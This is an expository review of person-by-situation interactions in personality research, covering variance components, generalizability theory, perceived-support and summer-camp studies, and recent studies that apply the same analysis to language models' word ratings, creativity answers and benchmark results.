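The feedback has doubled both the difference between Ann and Ben and the difference between the party and the meeting. Ann still leads Ben by the same amount in both settings, so there is no statistical interaction. Persons and situations each account for 50% of the variance, just as they do for the numbers in brackets, so nobody could tell from the variance shares that the strangers had responded to Ann and Ben at all.

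A statistical interaction can also occur without reciprocal influence. If one student fears heights and another fears exams, their ratings on the anxiety inventory will show a person-by-situation interaction, even though neither student changes the mountain ledge. Bowers's 21% is therefore evidence that people differ in how they respond to situations, but not that people and situations influence each other.

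The designs that produce variance tables also exclude much of what interactionist theory is about. The researcher decides which situations people meet, whereas outside the laboratory people avoid some situations and seek out others. Bowers emphasized this in his criticism of experiments. He also argued that the person and the situation are not really separable, because a situation exists for someone only through that person's way of perceiving it. This argument is hard to reconcile with his eleven studies, because computing a separate share for situations assumes that different people can be given the same situation.

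The confusion between these meanings was central to Olweus's 1977 critique. His objection is hard to answer, and interactionists largely accepted it. By 1983 Endler himself was writing that the variance approach shows only the relative contributions of persons, situations and their interactions, not the processes behind them, and that it has limited value for studying dynamic interaction. The usual defense, according to Krahé, was that most researchers preferred the dynamic concept in theory but tested the statistical one because they had no suitable methods for anything else. Peterson's 1979 work on relationships was an exception. In a relationship, the situation consists largely of another person's behavior, and the researcher can follow how each partner responds to the other.

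Emmons, Diener and Larsen (1985), in *Choice of Situations and Congruence Models of Interactionism*, tried to make reciprocal influence testable with two specific models. In the first, people choose and avoid situations according to their needs and dispositions. In the second, people feel better in situations that suit their personality, so an extravert should enjoy company more than an introvert does. *Person x situation interactions* reports a test of both models. People did not spend more time in settings where they felt more positive emotion, or less time in settings where they felt more negative emotion. Several of the predicted links between personality and feelings in particular situations appeared, but several others did not, possibly because people's moods were fairly consistent across situations. The paper concludes that meaningful interactions exist but "are not necessarily strong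 or easily predictable".

Schneider argued that self-selection should make statistical interactions hard to find. People join workplaces that suit them and leave those that don't, so a researcher studying one workplace sees a fairly uniform group. Without extreme people in extreme situations, interaction terms rarely reach significance. This is plausible, and studies of employee turnover support it. But it also makes the general theory difficult to refute. Bowers cited large statistical interactions as evidence for interactionism, while Schneider explained small ones as a result of the process that interactionists describe. If the theory can explain interactions of any size, a variance table can't support it.

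### The wrong index of variance

In 1975 Golding argued that percentages of variance, measured by omega squared, are a poor index of the psychological importance of persons and interactions, and he recommended the methods of generalizability theory instead. If the persons component is 1, the situations component is 9, and there is no interaction or error, persons account for only 10% of the total variance. Yet their rank order is identical in every situation, and the generalizability coefficient is 1.0, the highest possible value. Schneider quotes a similar argument from Epstein, who pointed out in 1979 that the persons' share also shrinks when the people in the sample are similar.

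Bowers's averages look less damaging to the case for traits by this standard. If we treat the 56% as residual and leave out the 10% for situations, the coefficient for one observation in one situation is 13 / (13 + 21 + 56) = 0.14. For an average over 20 situations, it is 13 / (13 + 77/20) = 0.77. As with the anxiety inventory, a small share of variance for persons is compatible with a fairly reliable average. Schneider gives an example from industrial psychology, where personality and biographical measures often correlated at around 0.60 with managers' eventual rank or relative salary. Rank and salary each reflect many separate acts.

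Averaging over repeated observations of the same behavior does much less. In a study of students' conscientiousness published in 1982, Mischel and Peake observed 19 kinds of behavior on 2 to 12 occasions each. Averaging over occasions raised the correlation of a behavior with itself from 0.29 to 0.65, but the correlation between different behaviors only from 0.08 to 0.13. Mischel and Peake concluded that psychologists should give up on cross-situational consistency. The variance components suggest a different conclusion. If each kind of behavior counts as a situation, the correlations between single observations imply shares of roughly 8% for persons, 21% for the interaction and 71% for the residual, leaving differences between behaviors out of the total. Averaging over more occasions reduces only the residual, while averaging over all 19 behaviors would also reduce the interaction. With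 an average correlation of 0.13 between behaviors, the standard formula gives a score averaged over all 19 a reliability of 0.74.

An interactionist can accept all of this. In Mischel and Peake's data the interaction is still more than twice as large as the main effect of persons, and it matters for predicting a particular act. Krahé also reports that even advocates of generalizability theory, such as Olweus, doubted that it could decide between the trait, situationist and interactionist positions. Each position was compatible with most values of the generalizability coefficient.

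### Interactions that depend on other interactions

Cronbach (1975) came to the problem from research on teaching, where psychologists had spent years looking for methods that suit some students and not others. In one promising study, Domino found that students did better when their style of learning matched what the instructor demanded. The predicted interaction appeared on every outcome except originality, on which independent students did better however the instructor ran the class. But Goldberg looked for the same kind of interaction in a large experiment with two courses and found it in only one.

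Cronbach's explanation was that interactions "are not confined to the first order". If the effect of matching students to instructors depends on the course, then student, instructor and course form a three-way interaction, which might in turn depend on the students' age or the decade. Ten factors can form 45 two-way and 120 three-way interactions, and even with only two levels per factor, there are 1,024 combinations of conditions to observe. Cronbach also warned that generalizations decay, so the earliest results might be out of date by the time a researcher had observed every combination.

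Cronbach's worry that interactions depend on further conditions is a serious problem for anybody who hoped they would provide the stable laws that traits had not. If a two-way interaction has opposite signs in two courses, a study that pools the courses may miss it, and a study of one course will produce a result that doesn't hold in the other. The worry is a weaker argument for going back to traits or situations, because main effects have the same problem. The average difference between two students also depends on the courses, ages and decades that the researcher happened to include. A researcher can add a suspected condition to the design as another facet and estimate how much variance it contributes, but this doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to vary. In Endler and Hunt's repeated testing, the three-way interaction accounted for no more than 11% of the variance.

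### The case for main effects first

The debate over percentages had mostly ended by the time Funder published *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009). He accepts that behavior depends on both the person and the situation, but he considers it a misuse of this idea to run an analysis of variance to see which is more powerful. He thinks interactions may turn out to be important, but that psychologists should first find out how persons and situations affect behavior on average. They have hardly begun to do this for situations, because they still lack good measures of them.

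Much of the noise in the data ends up in the interaction, and Funder thinks this is probably why robust and replicable interactions are so hard to find. Using Bowers's averages, the reliability of a person's particular reaction to one situation, with one observation per cell, is 21 / (21 + 56) = 0.27, compared with 0.77 for the person's average over 20 situations. The interaction component is larger than the person component, but each individual reaction is harder to measure because it rests on one observation, while the average rests on 20. Funder also cites data from Fournier and colleagues in which the stability of individual patterns was about 0.30, compared with about 0.80 for general dispositions.

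Funder also doubts that narrow descriptions explain much. A psychologist who learns that Mary is dominant at work but not at home may replace "dominant" with "dominant at work", then with "dominant at work in meetings", and so on. Each description predicts Mary's behavior better than the last, but comes closer to restating what the psychologist has already seen. Broad traits lead to riskier predictions. If somebody with many friends is extraverted, for example, they should also be energetic and like loud music, which the psychologist can check.

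A defender of interactions can reply that Funder's recommended order of work is not always possible. In the example of the two students who feared exams and parties, both main effects are zero, so a researcher who began with averages would have found nothing to study. Describing individual reactions also need not lead to an endless list of narrower traits. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016) uses generalizability theory to treat these reactions as differences between people's profiles of responses to the same situations. Predictions based on a profile can turn out wrong on the next occasion, just as predictions based on a trait can.

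## Repeated measurement of interactions in perceived support and children's behavior

The large interactions in the older studies may have been mostly noise, because many of those studies had only about one observation per pairing. The psychologist Brian Lakey and colleagues have measured the same pairings more than once for perceived support, a person's judgment that particular other people would help if needed. In their studies, several people, whom Lakey calls perceivers, rate the same possible supporters. The perceivers take the place of persons in the equation, and the supporters take the place of situations.

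Researchers used to assume that people judge support by how much help they have received. Lakey, Lutz and Scoboria (2004), in *The Information Used to Judge Supportiveness Depends on Whether the Judgment Reflects*, report that perceived support and received help share only about 9% of their variance. The two main effects are differences between perceivers, some of whom may regard nearly everyone as supportive, and differences between supporters, some of whom may seem supportive to nearly everyone. The interaction is disagreement about who is supportive, as when one student would rather take problems to Jill and another to Mary.

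### Two scores for every pairing

In the 2004 study, 80 undergraduates rated how supportive four characters from the sitcom *Friends* would be if the student knew them in real life. Every perceiver has to rate the same supporters, and few real people are well known to 80 students, so television characters were a practical choice. Lakey and colleagues excluded anyone who had watched the show fewer than five times.

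Each student answered 12 questions about how supportive each character was. The researchers computed one score from each half of the questions, which gives two observations for every pairing of student and character. When a student rates Monica unusually highly, given how the student rates the other characters and how other students rate Monica, the difference counts toward the interaction if it appears in both halves and toward the residual if it appears in only one.

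*Three Generalizability Studies of the Components of Perceived Coach Support* (Rees, Freeman and colleagues, 2012) used the same design with athletes. Club soccer players rated five well-known Premier League managers as if they played under them. University athletes watched two-minute videos of five coaches they did not know. Youth athletes rated five coaches who had trained them. The percentages are shares of a total that also includes the residual and differences between the two sets of questions.

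| Perceivers | Supporters | Interaction | Perceivers' share | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 soccer players | Premier League managers | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| 69 university athletes | Coaches on video | 41% | 20% | 26% |
| 51 youth athletes | Their own coaches | 44% | 22% | 29% |
| All 170 athletes | All 15 supporters | 35% | 18% | 21% |

The interaction was the largest component in every analysis. The supporters' share was statistically significant only in the combined analysis, because five coaches are too few to estimate how much coaches differ. In a 2010 meta-analysis of perceived support, Lakey found average shares of 62% for the interaction, 27% for perceivers and 7% for supporters. Rees and colleagues had expected more agreement about coaches than about other supporters, because athletes share fairly clear ideas of what a coach should do. The supporters' share of 21% in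 their study fits that expectation.

These interactions contain much less noise than the older ones. For the youth athletes, the three components account for 95% of the variance. Even if the other 5% were all residual, 90% of the variance in an athlete's particular view of a coach (44 / (44 + 5)) would recur from one half of the questions to the other. For the Premier League managers, the same calculation gives at least 55%. With Bowers's averages, the figure for one person's reaction to one situation was only 27%.

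However, the athletes answered both halves of the questionnaire in one sitting. An athlete who had argued with a coach that morning would probably have rated the coach lower on every question, and the analysis would have treated that temporary drop as a lasting opinion. Splitting the questions removes only question-specific noise, so researchers would have to measure again on another day to remove noise from the day itself.

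*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes two studies that measured people again later. Veenstra and colleagues (2011) had participants talk briefly with several strangers. Each participant's reactions predicted which strangers that participant would find unusually supportive weeks and months later. Gross and colleagues (2015) showed students short videos of several instructors at the start of a semester, and the students' ratings predicted which instructors they would find unusually effective after hour-long lectures. The review describes the teaching predictions as accurate but does not give the size of the correlations in either study. The results are still good evidence that the interaction isn't just passing mood. In Veenstra's study, though, a good first impression may have helped produce the later support, since people tend to open up to someone they like.

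If 62% is about right, many programs to improve social support wrongly assume that participants agree about who is supportive. Project staff usually select a few people who seem supportive and make them available to everyone. Matching each participant with a suitable supporter would make better use of the interaction. Veenstra's results suggest that a short conversation might be enough to choose the match.

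### When people rate one another

The social relations model, developed by the psychologist David Kenny and colleagues, makes a similar split when the members of a group rate each other. It is an equation much like the one for persons and situations:

> Ann's rating of Ben = grand mean + Ann as perceiver + Ben as target + Ann's relationship with Ben + residual

In a round-robin design, everyone rates everyone else, so each member has two main effects. For example, Ann's perceiver effect is how anxious she feels with people in general, and her target effect is how anxious she makes them. The relationship term is the interaction between perceiver and target. Nobody rates themselves, so each perceiver rates a slightly different set of people, and the formulas correct for this. Separating the relationship term from the residual still requires several questions or occasions, as in the coach studies.

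Round-robin data can also show whether relationships are mutual, such as whether Ben feels unusually calm with Ann when she feels unusually calm with him. Endler and Hunt could not test this with situations like an exam or a mountain ledge, which have no feelings to measure. Mutual feelings are closer to what interactionists meant by reciprocal influence than anything in an ordinary variance table, though they don't prove that Ann and Ben influenced each other.

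The review gives variance shares for several round-robin studies. The anxiety figures come from Ingraham and Wright's (1987) study of therapy groups, the leadership figures from a meta-analysis, and the others from an experiment in which groups of four strangers played a warfare video game in pairs.

| What the researchers measured | Interaction | Person | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety felt with another group member | 37% | 15% | 3% |
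| Leadership seen in another group member | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Game performance, rated by the player | 74% | 23% | 0% |
| Game performance, measured objectively | 35% | 63% | 0% |

The review concludes that anyone who looks for large interactions will very probably find them, for nearly any psychological construct. The table only partly supports this. The interaction is never negligible, but people agree fairly well about who is a leader, and a player's own skill explains more of the variance in objective performance than the pairing does. The interaction is also twice as large when players rate their own performance as when the researchers measure it, so some of a large interaction in ratings may come from how people feel about a pairing rather than from what happens in it.

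In one study, participants rated their own mothers, fathers and closest friends, and no two participants rated the same person. This nested design can't separate the supporter effect from the interaction, but that matters little for perceived support. On Lakey's averages, the supporter effect would make up only 7 / (7 + 62), or about 10%, of the combined component. For leadership, the corresponding share would be two thirds, so a researcher has to estimate the components in a crossed design before relying on a nested one.

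### The summer-camp study

In a study published in 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright studied 84 children at a residential summer camp to test whether interactions recur in observed behavior. The children were 7 to 13 years old, and observers watched each one for an average of 167 hours over six weeks (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*). The children had emotional disturbances, according to the caption to Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*. The results may not generalize to other children, but the study is far larger than Raush's, which had six boys.

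Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda object that we would learn little about a child elsewhere from the child's pattern of behavior in dining halls, even if that pattern were stable. So the researchers looked for features of situations that mattered to the children. In a preliminary study, they asked children and staff to describe particular children and noted the conditions in their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the encounter was positive or negative and whether the other person was an adult or another child.

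The researchers chose five situations on this basis. Three were negative:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child "time out", a short exclusion from the group's activity

In the two positive situations, another child made friendly contact or an adult praised the child. Each of these could happen almost anywhere in the camp. Being teased at lunch and being teased during woodwork counted as the same situation.

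The researchers calculated how often each child showed a behavior, such as verbal aggression, in each situation. They then subtracted the average for all the children in that situation and divided by the standard deviation. A child who scores 1 for being teased is one standard deviation more aggressive than the average child when teased. This removes the main effect of situations, because the average score in every situation is zero. A child's scores in the five situations make up a profile, which Mischel and Shoda also call an "if ... then ..." pattern. For example, if an adult warns the child, then the child becomes abusive, but if another child approaches in a friendly way, then the child doesn't react much.

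The researchers computed each profile twice, from separate sets of incidents, and correlated the two versions. Raising or lowering a whole profile doesn't change the correlation, so the child's average level of aggression doesn't affect it. That leaves the interaction and noise. If there were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

Two children illustrate the results. Child 9 scored above 2 when warned by an adult and below 0 when another child made friendly contact. Child 28's aggression relative to the other children was highest when another child made friendly contact, and was not particularly high when warned by an adult. The correlation between each child's two profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The table gives the averages over children.

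| Behavior | All five situations | Three negative situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |

All four averages across the five situations differ significantly from zero, but those for whining and prosocial talk are weak. Physical aggression has no average across all five because only one child all summer was physically aggressive when an adult gave praise.

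Looking at the three negative situations alone is a harder test, because a stable profile over all five could just mean that some children react badly to unpleasant encounters and others to pleasant ones. The children's patterns of verbal aggression and compliance recurred even within these three situations, so they must also depend on the kind of unpleasant encounter. For whining, the correlation almost disappeared, so its modest stability may depend mainly on the difference between pleasant and unpleasant encounters.

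Only the average over many children shows that profiles recur, because a single child's correlation, based on five points, is very imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for Child 28 runs from about −0.69 to 0.96, so we can't tell whether this child had a stable profile. Correlations based on three situations are even less precise. If profiles were pure noise, half of these correlations would be above 0.7 or below −0.7.

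If we treat the average correlation as a reliability, a little under half of the variance in a profile of verbal aggression is stable, and about a fifth for prosocial talk, even after six weeks of close observation. Funder's worry that noise ends up in the interaction was therefore reasonable, but for aggression and compliance the interaction clearly contains stable variance as well as noise.

Mischel and Shoda draw the stronger conclusion that averaging over situations removes information about "the person's most distinctive qualities". The correlations do not establish this, because they leave out the children's average levels and so cannot be compared with the main effect of persons. A child with a nearly flat profile also counts as much in the average correlation as a child whose behavior varies enormously. Finding correlations above zero only rules out a theory in which nothing about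 a person matters except their average, and few trait psychologists would insist on that theory.

Repeated measurement also doesn't remove an observer's lasting bias about a particular child, which could make that child's profile look stable.

The stability of profiles may differ between people. Mischel and Shoda reexamined the 1982 data on conscientiousness from 63 college students. Profile stability averaged near 0.5 among students who considered themselves consistent and was trivial among the others. Yet the first group was no more consistent than the second from one kind of situation to another. Perhaps students who call themselves consistent mean that they behave the same way each time a situation recurs, for example by always doing their reading and never tidying their room. *Idiographic Traits*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, similarly reports that individual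 patterns are consistent over time for some people but not for all. An average stability of 0.47 could therefore combine children with very reliable patterns and children with none.

### A few types of person and situation

A large interaction is awkward to describe even if it is stable. The 140 Leuven students who rated their anxiety in 11 situations have 1,540 separate person-by-situation effects, and a list of them would explain nothing. Van Mechelen and Kiers used three-mode component analysis to summarize the data. It looks for a few dimensions on which persons differ, a few on which situations differ and a few on which responses differ. It then reconstructs every rating from them:

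> rating ≈ sum of (person score × situation score × response score × core value)

The sum runs over all combinations of a person dimension, a situation dimension and a response dimension. Each combination has a core value, which is how strongly people high on that person dimension show that kind of response in that kind of situation. In a made-up example from Van Mechelen and Kiers, John scores 2 on a person dimension for freezing when physically threatened. A dangerous dog scores 3 on physical threat, thought blocking scores 1 on freezing, and the core value for this combination is 3. All other combinations contribute zero, so the reconstructed rating is 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 18.

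For the real data, the researchers first removed the averages that all students shared and rescaled the responses to make them comparable. They chose three situation dimensions (being judged by others, physical danger and being alone in the woods), four response dimensions (avoidance, bodily arousal such as sweating and a racing heart, sickness, and needing the toilet) and six person dimensions. The table describes students who score high on each person dimension.

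| Person dimension | Where the anxiety appears | What form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being judged | Avoidance |
| 2 | All three kinds of situation | Needing the toilet |
| 3 | Alone in the woods | All four, especially avoidance and arousal |
| 4 | Physical danger | All four, especially avoidance |
| 5 | Being judged | Sickness |
| 6 | Being judged, and to some extent danger | Bodily arousal |

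The fourth dimension is a pure case of person-by-situation interaction, since the students it describes show every kind of reaction, but mainly to one kind of situation. The second dimension belongs to the person-by-response interaction. The first, fifth and sixth each combine a kind of situation with a kind of reaction, so they belong to the three-way interaction.

These are dimensions rather than categories, so one student can score high on several. The correlations between them are all positive, from 0.22 to 0.60, presumably because some students are more anxious in general, which is the main effect of persons.

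The summary replaces 21,560 ratings with about 1,000 numbers and accounts for 41.1% of the variance left after the shared averages were removed. Based on the variance components, persons and their two-way interactions made up about half of that remaining variance, so 41.1% is a fairly good fit. Some of the 41.1% may come from the three-way interaction or from fitting noise.

Two of the situation dimensions, interpersonal stress and physical danger, have reasonable support, because Levin also found them when he applied the method to the same inventory in 1965. The third is doubtful as a type, because only one situation scores high on it. It was reasonably stable when Van Mechelen and Kiers analyzed halves of their data, but nobody knows whether these students would also have feared similar situations, such as being in an empty parking garage.

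Van Mechelen and Kiers also looked for psychological causes of the dimensions. Mischel and Shoda's theory explains people's profiles by how they interpret situations, what they expect, feel and value, and what they believe they can do, so the students answered a second questionnaire about these. Students who scored high on the physical danger dimension tended to see physical danger as threatening. This correlation was 0.37, higher than for any other kind of threat, but the dimension correlated about as strongly (0.38) with avoiding being judged. The first of the person dimensions correlated more strongly than the others with nearly everything on the second questionnaire, so these results are weak evidence that each dimension has its own psychological cause.

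Sorting people and events into types can also hide an interaction. Depression researchers once classified people as dependent or self-critical, and events as personal conflicts or failures at work or school. They expected dependent people to become depressed after conflicts, and self-critical people after failures. The early results were promising but did not replicate well. *Understanding the P×S Aspect* uses simulated data to show one way this can happen. The same scores, with a very strong interaction, can fit the two-by-two scheme perfectly or not at all, depending on which people and events fall into which category. The paper recommends estimating the full interaction first, then checking how much of it the categories capture.

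### The recurrence test

Together, these studies suggest treating an interaction as a property of the person only if it recurs when the person meets the same situations again and predicts how the person will behave in new situations of the same type. Noise does neither, and a child's lasting quarrel with one camp counselor recurs without predicting how the child will behave with other counselors.

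Suppose that, with the main effects removed, children's aggression when warned by different adults has a variance of 20. Of this, 6 comes from how each child reacts to a type of adult, such as strict ones, 6 comes from how each child reacts to particular adults, and 8 is noise. If researchers observe the same children with the same adults again, the two sets of scores should correlate at (6 + 6) / 20 = 0.60. With new adults of the same types, the correlation should be 6 / 20 = 0.30. If the correlation with new adults were zero, the reactions to the original adults would still be real, but they would be of little use for predicting how a child will treat anyone else.

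The camp study falls between these two cases. The second set of incidents was new and occurred in different places and activities. But the children were in the same camp all summer, presumably with many of the same counselors and bullies, so the figure of 0.47 for verbal aggression may partly reflect particular relationships. The support and teaching studies show recurrence with the same people over several months, which is impressive, but they did not test for it with new people. The Leuven students answered the anxiety inventory only once, so the recurrence of their dimensions has not been tested.

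To predict how a person will react to a new situation, we need to know which features of situations they react to. Lutz and Lakey (2001) gave participants descriptions of more than 100 possible supporters with different personalities, and estimated how much weight each participant gave to each trait. The weights differed significantly between participants. Suppose Ann's rating of a supporter is half the supporter's agreeableness score, and Ben's is half the openness score. A new colleague who scores 4 on agreeableness and 2 on openness should get a 2 from Ann and a 1 from Ben, while a colleague with the opposite scores should get a 1 from Ann and a 2 from Ben. The interaction follows entirely from the weights, so it can be predicted even for people neither of them has met.

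This method requires someone to describe the new colleague's traits. Observers agree only moderately when they rate the same person, and their agreement accounts for about 30% of the variance in ratings. If Ann comes to find the colleague disagreeable but others don't, a prediction based on their descriptions will be wrong even if her weights are exactly right.

A failed prediction can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong types of situation. Mischel and Shoda warn that behavior will not vary in a stable way across situations that differ only in ways that don't matter to the people involved. This is plausible, but anyone who believes in a particular interaction can use it to excuse every failed prediction. For a fair test, the researcher has to define the types before observing the new situations, as Shoda and colleagues did when they chose their five types from what the children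 and staff had said.

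## Language models rating words and writing ideas

Shoda, Mischel and Wright needed a summer to observe the same children in the same kinds of situation often enough. Researchers can send a language model the same prompt again a second later, so separating the interaction from resampling variance takes very little effort. They have done this with models that rated words, listed uses for a plastic bottle and solved problems, and the variance shares differ widely between these tasks.

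### Ten models and 107,083 words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales. They took the scales from studies in which people had rated words for qualities such as concreteness, funniness or valence (how positive or negative a word is). For the gender scale, for example, each prompt contained one word and an explanation that 1 means very feminine and 7 very masculine, and the model had to answer with a single number. Every model rated every word five times on each scale, producing 74.9 million ratings.

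The analysis of each scale uses the equation for persons and situations, with words as the situations. The labels are confusing to readers from personality psychology because "Trait" refers to the word's main effect, not to anything about the model.

| Label in the study | Component | Average share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Main effect of words | 32.1% |
| Idiosyncrasy | Interaction of model and word | 16.9% |
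| Bias and Residual | Main effect of models, and resampling variance | 51.0% together |

Kriegmair and Wulff show the split between the last two only in a chart. Even if all 51.0% were resampling variance, a model's average deviation on a word over five ratings would have a reliability of 16.9 / (16.9 + 51.0/5) = 0.62, well above the 0.27 for Bowers's averages.

The interaction accounts for 4.8% of the variance in ratings of valence, 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association. Some of this range is probably due to the scales rather than the models. Most words have no obvious gender, which leaves the models little to agree on. For valence, the models rated positivity and negativity separately, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. This cancels out any tendency a model has to give a particular word high numbers whatever the question.

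To check whether noise could have produced the interaction, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data for ten imaginary models that differed only by a constant and random noise. They fitted the full equation to these data 100 times per scale. The spurious interaction never reached 0.033% of the variance, so noise is not a plausible explanation. But with five ratings in each of more than a million cells per scale, noise was less of a concern than a systematic cause, such as the way a model uses number scales, which this test cannot rule out.

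The researchers also tested whether a model's deviations on different scales are related. For example, a model that rates "thunder" as unusually masculine might also rate it as unusually exciting. For each model, they predicted its deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, using a form of regression that keeps the weights small. They fitted the regression on four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest. Then they repeated the prediction with another model's deviations and compared how much variance each explained.

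A model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as another model's did. For the raw ratings, the ratios were only 1.16 to 1.49, because raw ratings also contain what all the models agree on. These results are good evidence that the deviations not only recur on the same words but also form a pattern particular to each model. However, the paper reports only the ratios, and a ratio of 2 could mean 60% of the variance against 30%, or 2% against 1%. The patterns could therefore be distinctive but still rather weak.

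### Is individuality in the interaction?

Kriegmair and Wulff state that individuality lies in the interaction, and that models have genuine individuality if the interaction is substantial and larger than the main effect of models. Their averages would meet this condition only if resampling variance exceeded 34.1% of the total.

The condition is too strict, because it treats a large, consistent difference between models as evidence against their individuality. In the creativity study by Haase and colleagues, GPT 5.2 listed 14 times as many ideas as Mistral Nemo on average. The main effect of models was far larger than the interaction, but it would be odd to conclude that the two models lack individuality in how much they write.

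The label "Bias" assumes that a model's average rating reflects how it uses numbers, not how it interprets the words. Research with personality questionnaires gives this some support. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire, separating the trait that items are meant to measure from a general tendency to give high or low answers. Models differed from one another mainly in this tendency, whereas people differed mainly in the trait. Five models gave the same number for every item, including items with opposite meanings.

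The word ratings can't separate a habit of agreeing from a real tendency in the same way, because Kriegmair and Wulff did not ask each question in both directions. The concern is greatest for their morality scale, which is the only one on which models had to agree or disagree with a statement and the one the paper singles out for a substantial main effect of models. Differences in how readily models agree could produce that effect, but so could real differences in how strongly they connect words with morality.

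Response habits can also be counted as interaction. Suppose one model rates three words 1, 4 and 7, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both models average 4 and put the words in the same order, so they differ only in how readily they use the ends of the scale. The equation has no term for this difference, so a fifth of the variation among the six ratings counts as interaction.

Two results suggest that stretching the scale is not the main source of the 16.9%. Stretching creates the largest interactions where the words differ most, yet valence has a large main effect of words and the smallest interaction. Stretching would also make every model's deviations a multiple of the same word averages. Another model's deviations would then predict a model's deviations about as well as its own do, and the ratios would be close to 1, but they are not.

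A coherent pattern could still come from something other than evaluation. If one model interprets "crane" as a bird and another as a machine, their ratings of its sound, feel and social relevance will all differ. A model that has learned little about a rare word may also deviate on every scale. The scale for the school grade at which students know a word has a right answer, so when two models give different ratings, at least one is wrong.

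Kriegmair and Wulff contrast their result with earlier work that could tell models apart but not explain the differences. Sun et al. (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. Kriegmair and Wulff attribute this mostly to surface style, such as favorite phrases and formatting. That seems too dismissive, since the patterns persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the texts.

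The word ratings are numerous but come from a narrow range of conditions. Each scale had one prompt template (two for valence), so the study cannot separate a model's response to the prompt's wording from its response to the rated words. The researchers also switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning, and all ten models were open-weight models with 14 to 235 billion parameters. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when words appear in context and whether they predict any other behavior, so a model's tendency to rate "thunder" as masculine is not yet evidence of how it would treat a user.

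### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues gave 12 models a standard creativity task, listing unusual uses for a plastic bottle. One of the ten prompts was the plain instruction, and four were minor variations with different wording, order, formatting or spelling mistakes. The other five used well-known prompting techniques, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. An automated system scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores within each answer. They also counted the ideas in each answer, which creativity researchers call fluency.

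| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Resampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The shares are percentages of the total variance of single answers. Haase and colleagues estimated the interaction separately from the resampling variance. They report its share only for originality, and the 10.8% for fluency is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares from 100%. Their published averages and standard deviations for all 120 cells give similar results, with an interaction of about 13% for originality and 12% for fluency.

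With 100 answers per cell, these interactions contain almost no noise. For originality, a model's particular reaction to a prompt has a reliability of 12.07 / (12.07 + 10.56/100) = 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a single answer. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first when told that it was the most creative person on the planet and eleventh when told to think step by step, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second on every prompt.

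The main effect of models is less certain than its narrow 95% interval suggests. Haase and colleagues put its share of the variance in originality at 40.25 to 41.60%, but they calculated the interval by resampling answers within each cell, so it doesn't account for how the share might change with other models or prompts. On the published cell averages, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro alone would lower the models' share from 39% to 22% and raise the prompts' share from 36% to 47%.

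The fluency results depend just as heavily on a few models. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 account for about 80% of the variation between the models' averages, because they averaged more than 150 ideas per answer while the other ten models averaged between 11 and 48. GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 contribute 93% of the resampling variance. When told to think step by step, GPT 5.1 listed 248 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 188. Gemini 3 Pro's standard deviation never exceeded 3, so a single figure of 33.7% doesn't describe either model.

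Haase and colleagues' averages suggest that prompts substantially affect how many ideas a model produces. The plain instruction produced 58 ideas on average and the creative persona only 20. Haase and colleagues conclude from the prompts' 4.2% share of the variance that prompts have little impact, but that share is small because the two GPT models make the total variance so large. The persona also affected the models unequally, cutting GPT 5.2 from 177 ideas to 42 and Mistral Nemo from 11 to 9, and this difference counts toward the interaction.

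Most of the prompts' share of the variance in originality comes from three techniques, which are the creative persona, advice to think across different domains, and a warning against generic ideas. Prompts with these techniques averaged 3.81 to 3.89, while the other seven averaged 3.46 to 3.63. If the prompts had included only the minor variations, their share would have been much smaller.

Some of the models' main effect could also come from the scoring system, which tended to give longer ideas higher scores (correlation 0.35). Gemini 3 Pro wrote the longest ideas, but it still ranked first after the researchers adjusted for length. A more serious limit is that the instructions varied but the object was always a plastic bottle, so we cannot estimate how much the originality ranking would change with a brick or a paper clip. Each model also ran on its provider's default settings, so the model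 effect includes differences in temperature that a user could change.

### Problems with right and wrong answers

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on six benchmarks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and writing sonnets. They ran most combinations of model and benchmark 30 times. In a second experiment, they kept the model fixed and compared ten reasoning strategies, such as answering directly or searching through several lines of reasoning.

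Each benchmark consists of 50 to 109 separate items, so this design has two levels of situation, benchmark and item, and two corresponding interactions. A model that is good at programming but bad at sonnets contributes to the interaction of model and benchmark. A model that fails one programming problem but solves harder ones contributes to the interaction of model and item. By the logic of the recurrence test, only the first interaction helps predict how the model will do on new problems of the same type.

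These interactions and item difficulty accounted for most of the variance. Repeat effects accounted for only 0.6% in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies, while 26.7% and 24.8%, respectively, remained unexplained. Potatmitis and colleagues treat this residual as a puzzle because the analysis already accounts for the benchmark, item, system and repeat.

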